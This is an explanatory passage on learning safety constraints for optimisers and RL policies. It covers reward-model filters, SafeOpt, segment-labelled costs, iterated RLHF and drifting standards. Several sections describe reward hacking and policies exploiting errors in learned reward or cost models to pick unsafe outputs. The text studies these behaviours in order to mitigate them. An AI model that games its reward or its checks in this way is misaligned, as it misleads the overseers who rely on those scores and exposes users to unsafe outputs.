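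| 10 samples instead of 500 | Amplification | 10% |
| Random choice among admitted responses | Amplification | 1% |
| Reviewer who catches 90%, then sees the next-ranked response | Final choice | 39% |
| Reviewer who catches 90%, with no answer after a rejection | Final choice | 10% |

Random choice looks best here only because the table leaves out benefit. Choosing at random discards all of the reward model's information about which answers are useful.

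New labels are most useful near the outputs the optimiser chooses. In the boundary case, labelling 1,000 random responses would uncover about ten false acceptances, whereas labelling 1,000 responses returned by the optimiser would uncover about 990. After the constraint is retrained, the optimiser may exploit the errors that remain, so one round of labels may not be enough.

A stricter threshold helps only if the filter gives unsafe responses lower scores than safe ones. In Wachi and colleagues' toy problem, the filter scored safe candidates at 0.95 and false acceptances at 0.90, so raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.92 would have removed every false acceptance without removing any safe candidates. If the scores had been reversed, the same change would have removed every safe candidate and left only the unsafe ones.

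Thind and colleagues set the margin by checking the optimiser's own decisions. Before deployment, the designer draws sample tasks, lets the optimiser solve them and tests the resulting decisions against the true constraint. For example, if 59 decisions in a row are acceptable under a margin fixed in advance, the designer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. In their experiments, every margin certified by their full method kept failures within its target on new tasks. At equal cost, the method produced no more violations than the alternatives in 57 of 62 comparisons. The guarantee holds only if new tasks resemble the sampled ones and the test is reliable. A simulator can provide a reliable test for a water network, but testing acceptability depends on people's judgement.

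Another option is to weaken optimisation only where the reward is uncertain. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) reduces the reward wherever value estimates or annotators disagree. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents, but in small grid worlds with three simulated annotators. The method assumes that any safety constraints are correct and that disagreement is greatest where the reward is most wrong. It offers no protection when all the models overrate the same unsafe response.

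A second filter trained on the same labels as the first has a similar weakness. Even if the two filters' errors are independent, adding the second helps less as N grows, because the search has more chances to find an unacceptable response that both filters admit.

Human review of the final choice can catch errors from either stage, but its value depends on what the system does after a rejection. In the boundary case, a sample of 500 contains about five unsafe responses, all ranked above the safe ones. If the system offers the next-ranked response after each rejection, the reviewer has to catch every unsafe one to stop any from getting through. The system can avoid this by giving no answer after a rejection, or by starting again with a much smaller sample.

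## Learning the constraint while the system is acting

A passenger can reject a ride only after taking it, whereas a reviewer can reject a chatbot's answer before a user sees it. An unacceptable ride in a simulator takes a little time and provides useful feedback, but on a real road it can frighten or injure somebody.

Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, describe the difference as a budget of failures. Some problems allow many failures, for instance when a failure only crashes an expensive simulation. Others allow none, because a single failure could break a machine or kill a person. They also separate requirements that only the final choice must meet, such as that customers like a cookie, from requirements that every trial must meet, such as that the cookie doesn't cause an allergic reaction.

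A limit on average violations doesn't protect the people in the trials. *Safe Convex Learning under Uncertain Constraints* (Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour, 2019) accepts such a limit for an advertising budget, where only the total matters, but not for medical treatment. Its method instead bounds the probability that even one trial violates the constraint. If each of 100 independent trials has a 5% chance of being unacceptable, at least one almost certainly will be. To keep the total risk at 5%, the method allows each of the 100 trials a risk of 0.05%.

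### Safe exploration with SafeOpt

Safe exploration means learning about untried behaviours using only trials that are very probably acceptable. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, does this by working outwards from a behaviour already known to be acceptable. It assumes that similar behaviours get similar ratings. If a rating f can change by at most L per unit of distance, and l(x) is a pessimistic estimate of the rating of x, then SafeOpt may try another behaviour x′ when

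l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where d is the distance between the two and h is the lowest acceptable rating. Higher ratings are better here, and the same rating serves as both objective and acceptability score.

Suppose a car has ten suspension settings, passengers rate each from 0 to 10, and a rating below 4 is unacceptable. The ratings of neighbouring settings differ by at most 2 points. The car starts at setting 2, which passengers are known to accept, and collects enough ratings at each setting that the pessimistic estimate is 0.4 below the average.

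| Setting rated | Average rating | Pessimistic estimate | Guaranteed one setting away | Newly allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 4.1 | 1 and 3 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 5.1 | 4 |
| 4 | 7.0 | 6.6 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 3.1 | None |

The search settles on setting 3, rated 7.5. Passengers would have rated setting 9 a 9, but the car never tries it. Setting 6, rated 3.5, makes the car sway unpleasantly, and ratings of the settings below 6 can't guarantee that any setting above it is acceptable. More ratings wouldn't help, because even knowing that setting 5 rates exactly 5.5 guarantees only a 3.5 at setting 6. The car would therefore stop at 5 even if the true rating of setting 6 were an acceptable 4.5. A second starting point would solve the problem. If another model of the car already used setting 9 successfully, the same rule would immediately allow settings 7, 8 and 10.

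Sui and colleagues therefore promise only the best option that can be reached in this way, to within a chosen accuracy. Among the allowed options, SafeOpt considers those that could still be the best and those whose ratings could make new options available. It tries whichever of these has the most uncertain rating. In their experiments on film recommendations and spinal cord stimulation for injured patients, a standard search method that tried the option with the highest optimistic estimate did not stay within the limit.

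The guarantee depends on L. If the designer wrongly assumed that neighbouring settings differ by at most 1 point, the ratings of setting 3 would seem to guarantee 7.1 − 3 = 4.1 at setting 6, and passengers would get an unacceptable ride. If L is too large, the search stops early. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applies SafeOpt to the controllers of small four-rotor aircraft, starting from a controller known to be safe. This version replaces L with the lower confidence limit of a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts each option's score from the scores of similar options. The designer no longer has to guess L, but a model that assumes too much similarity between options would lead to the same mistake.

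SafeOpt also constrains the expected rating rather than each individual rating. If setting 4 has an average rating of 7, the algorithm treats it as acceptable even if one passenger in twenty finds it sickening.

### Ten options on a line

Lindner and colleagues measured how much this kind of caution slows learning. They placed ten options at equal distances between 0 and 1 and set each option's benefit and harm equal to its position. The limit on harm was 0.25, so the best acceptable option was the highest one below that limit. One method always chose the most beneficial of the options it was already certain were acceptable. G-ACOL, the greedy version of ACOL, could also test options that might be unacceptable, and needed far fewer queries.

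The reason is easiest to see if the learner knows the limit and that harm is proportional to position, but doesn't know the slope. The slope affects harm most at the far end, so noise in the answers matters least there. One answer about the option at 1 gives as much information about the slope as 20 answers about an option at 0.22. A learner confined to the acceptable end therefore needs more answers to estimate the slope equally well.

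The experiment supports letting the learner break the limit in a simulator, where a violation harms nobody, but not on the road, because the comparison counted queries and did not penalize violations. Suppose one method needs 100 queries, 60 of which involve a violation, and another needs 1,000 queries with no violations. The second is better if avoiding one violation is worth more than 15 extra queries, as it surely is when violations frighten passengers.

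The cautious method was also a poor stand-in for SafeOpt. It chose trials for their benefit and did not try to open up new options. It had no known acceptable option to start from, so Lindner and colleagues let it pick options at random until it was sure of one, and some of those first picks could have been unacceptable. In their other test problems, where the acceptable options were not all connected, it got stuck.

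A designer can test the boundary freely in a simulator and then use a clearly acceptable result as the starting point on the road. The starting point needs a margin because people may tolerate a close pass on a screen that they would not tolerate in a moving car.

### Labels for stretches of behaviour

SafeOpt chooses among whole behaviours, each described by a few numbers. A policy that acts hundreds of times in a row is harder to judge, because a passenger who dislikes a journey may not say which moment was wrong. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, infer the moments from labels on longer stretches. Their method repeats five steps:

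1. The current policy carries out a batch of runs.
2. The algorithm selects the runs that contain at least a set number of situations that no evaluator has seen before.
3. An evaluator watches each selected run, divided into segments, and labels a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it.
4. Every moment inherits the label of its segment, and a neural network learns to predict these labels.
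5. A standard algorithm with a Lagrange multiplier improves the policy, using the predictions as the cost.

The fourth step is less exact than multiplying the probabilities that each moment is safe, but over long segments that product gets close to zero, which makes training unstable. For example, if each of 500 moments is 99% likely to be safe, the whole segment has only a 0.7% chance of being safe.

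Inherited labels can only err by marking safe behaviour as unsafe. For example, if waiting at a junction is harmless but occurs in 60 unsafe segments and 40 safe ones, because drivers often do something reckless afterwards, the method marks waiting as unsafe. An unsafe manoeuvre never appears in a segment labelled safe, so the inferred cost is never lower than the true cost. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy within the limit on inferred cost is therefore also within the limit on true cost. The proof requires labels for every situation and an evaluator who never misses a violation.

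They tested the method on eleven simulated robot tasks and three driving scenarios. A script with access to the true cost supplied the labels. The table shows five of the robot tasks. In Point Circle and Blocked Swimmer the robot must stay within boundaries, in Walker2d it must keep below a speed limit, and in the two Goal tasks it must avoid obstacles. Violations are measured as a share of steps in the first three rows and as a total cost in the last two.

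| Task | Runs shown | Labels per run | Reward, learned cost | Reward, known cost (best run) | Violations, learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 890 | 1 | 36.4 | 45.3 | 1.9% |
| Blocked Swimmer | 647 | 1 | 16.1 | 22.6 | 0.01% |
| Walker2d | 4,170 | 1 | 2,783 | 2,947 | 0.05% |
| Point Goal | 7,892 | Up to 1,000 | 24.7 | 26.2 | 35.1 (limit 40) |
| Car Goal | 3,867 | Up to 1,000 | 24.3 | 27.4 | 41.3 (limit 40) |

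In seven of the eleven tasks, the policy earned roughly 80% or more of the reward that the best run with a known cost earned. In the driving scenarios, it was about as safe as a policy trained on the true cost. Selecting unfamiliar runs worked better than selecting runs at random or by the model's uncertainty, with about 2,000 runs shown for each method.

The harder tasks needed many more labels than runs. Collisions with small obstacles are so brief that the researchers had to label every step separately, which took as many as 7.9 million labels for Point Goal. At one label per second, a person would need about 2,200 hours. The driving scenarios also needed step-by-step labels, because untrained policies behaved so badly that almost every long segment would have contained a violation. One label per run is realistic for people only in tasks where a whole run can plausibly be acceptable.

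A learned cost can be used to train more than one system. Chirra and colleagues inferred costs while training Point, the easiest of the simulated robots to control, then used them to train a four-legged robot on two of the same tasks without new labels. The four-legged robot kept within the limits about as well as one trained on the true cost, but earned somewhat less reward.

The method learns from violations, so it should be used in a simulator. Later work, such as *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, addresses learning outside a simulator.

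#### Why excessive caution goes uncorrected

If the inferred cost of a behaviour is too low, the policy tries the behaviour and an evaluator's label corrects the error. If the cost is too high, the policy avoids the behaviour, so it gets no new labels and the error remains. Chirra and colleagues suggest that this is one reason their policies became too cautious when the algorithm kept only recent labels. SafeOpt similarly gets no data beyond setting 6.

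Raising the limit slightly improved the reward in one task, but the proof no longer applies if the increase is larger than the error it is meant to offset. A safer remedy is to ask people about recordings or simulations of the avoided behaviours, so the system doesn't have to carry them out.

### New policies leave old labels behind

Labels describe the system's past behaviour. Suppose a designer collects 10,000 labelled answers from a chatbot, and only one of them presents dangerous instructions as fiction. If the learned score for that style is 5 points higher than for other answers, and the weight β on staying near the original model is 1, the best policy uses the style in about 1.5% of answers. If β is 0.5, the policy uses it in about 69% of answers, so the cost model's estimates for most of the chatbot's output depend on a single label.

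Dynamic constraint learning refits its model as the search moves, but always to the same data. Iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback collects new labels on the latest policy's output. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of it with a small language model. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a much larger model labelled the pairs in place of human judges. The researchers then trained a new reward model and then a new policy.

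After one round, policies that moved far from the original model kept high learned scores, but their true scores, as judged by the larger model, fell below zero. After four rounds, the true scores stayed positive at the same distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some gap between learned and true scores remained.

Reward models trained on the labels from all rounds did much better than those trained on only the latest labels or on a sample of fixed size. Restarting each round from the original model was also much safer than continuing from the latest policy. When Wolf and colleagues continued from a policy that had already exploited the reward model, the policy could not recover, and its average true score in the third and fourth rounds never rose above zero.

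The study concerns a learned objective rather than a constraint, but the same shift in behaviour affects a cost model. The result is probably a best case for relabelling, because the simulated judge never tired or changed its standards. The remaining gap is also more serious for a constraint, because safety hacking can lead the system to choose the few remaining false acceptances often. A small average error after four rounds is therefore not enough to declare the constraint finished.

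### When to stop asking

ACOL stops when no undecided option could change the choice. SafeOpt can stop when it has estimated the ratings of all options still worth trying to a chosen accuracy. Usmanova and colleagues' method stops when the possible gain from continuing is small enough. It moves gradually through a continuous range of options, estimating several unknown linear limits from noisy measurements near its current position. At each step it calculates how much better any acceptable option could be and adds a margin for error. If the estimated gain is at most 3 minutes of travel time and could be off by 1 minute, a designer willing to give up 5 minutes can stop. Halving the permitted loss takes roughly four times as many measurements. Some measurements may fall just outside the limits, so a designer who can't allow this has to tighten the limits slightly.

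Chirra and colleagues don't fix the number of runs they show evaluators. They show fewer as the policy settles down and fewer situations are new, and the questions resume automatically if the policy starts doing something unfamiliar.

All four rules assume that people's standards stay the same. Under a novelty rule, the system would ask nothing if passengers came to dislike a familiar manoeuvre. SafeOpt never withdraws an option it has allowed, because its estimates can only narrow. The designer therefore needs a separate trigger for repeating old questions, such as a complaint, a new group of users or a fixed date. For example, the designer could show 100 passengers a ride that 90% used to accept. If only 80 accept it now, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a result that low would occur about once in 500 such checks if nothing had changed.

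### When current behaviour turns out to be unacceptable

If passengers reject what the car is doing, it needs a fallback while the designer investigates. The obvious choice is the last behaviour that people clearly accepted, but the car may not be able to switch to it at once. For example, it can't simply return to its lane halfway through overtaking. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez describe algorithms that enter a situation only if they can get back to a known safe one through safe situations alone. The designer therefore has to check that the car has a safe way back before it begins a manoeuvre. A person can also take control or end the run, and Chirra and colleagues mention methods that learn from such interventions.

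The designer then has to find out what else depended on the mistaken judgement. In the suspension example, the car may use setting 1, which it has never tried, only because passengers liked setting 2. If they now reject setting 2, setting 1 is no longer justified either. Setting 4 has its own ratings and can stay, unless the rejection reflects a general change in standards.

For a language model, Wolf and colleagues' results favour going back to an earlier version and retraining it on the old and new labels together. But if standards have changed, some of the old labels are wrong, and keeping them all would pull the constraint towards the old limit. Relabelling a sample of the old answers would show how many to discard.

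### Standards that move

Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez list thresholds that change over time as an open question. Outside events, such as a new law or a widely reported accident, can change a threshold. The system can also change it, because people judge its behaviour by what they have become used to.

Suppose passengers accept a car that passes cyclists up to 10% closer than they are used to. The car starts at 1.5 metres. Each year the designer asks passengers, but not cyclists, what distance they accept, and the optimiser chooses the smallest distance passengers allow. After five years, the car passes at 0.89 metres. Passengers accepted every reduction, although none of them would have accepted the final distance at the start.

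The measured limit can also move even when nobody changes their mind. If 30 of 100 passengers find the rides unacceptable and 20 of those stop using the service, the share of objectors among those who remain falls from 30% to 12.5%. A survey of current users would make the service look more acceptable than before. Also surveying former users would correct this error, and surveying people who have never used the service would help separate the effect of habit from a change in public opinion.

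Such comparisons can show that the system caused a change, but not whether the designer should adjust the limit to match it. Passengers who have ridden for a year may have learned that close passes are less dangerous than they feared, or they may just have stopped noticing the danger. Accident records can help decide between these explanations. They can't settle how much fear a cyclist should have to put up with, so a designer who lets the limit follow passengers' habits has already made a judgment about that.
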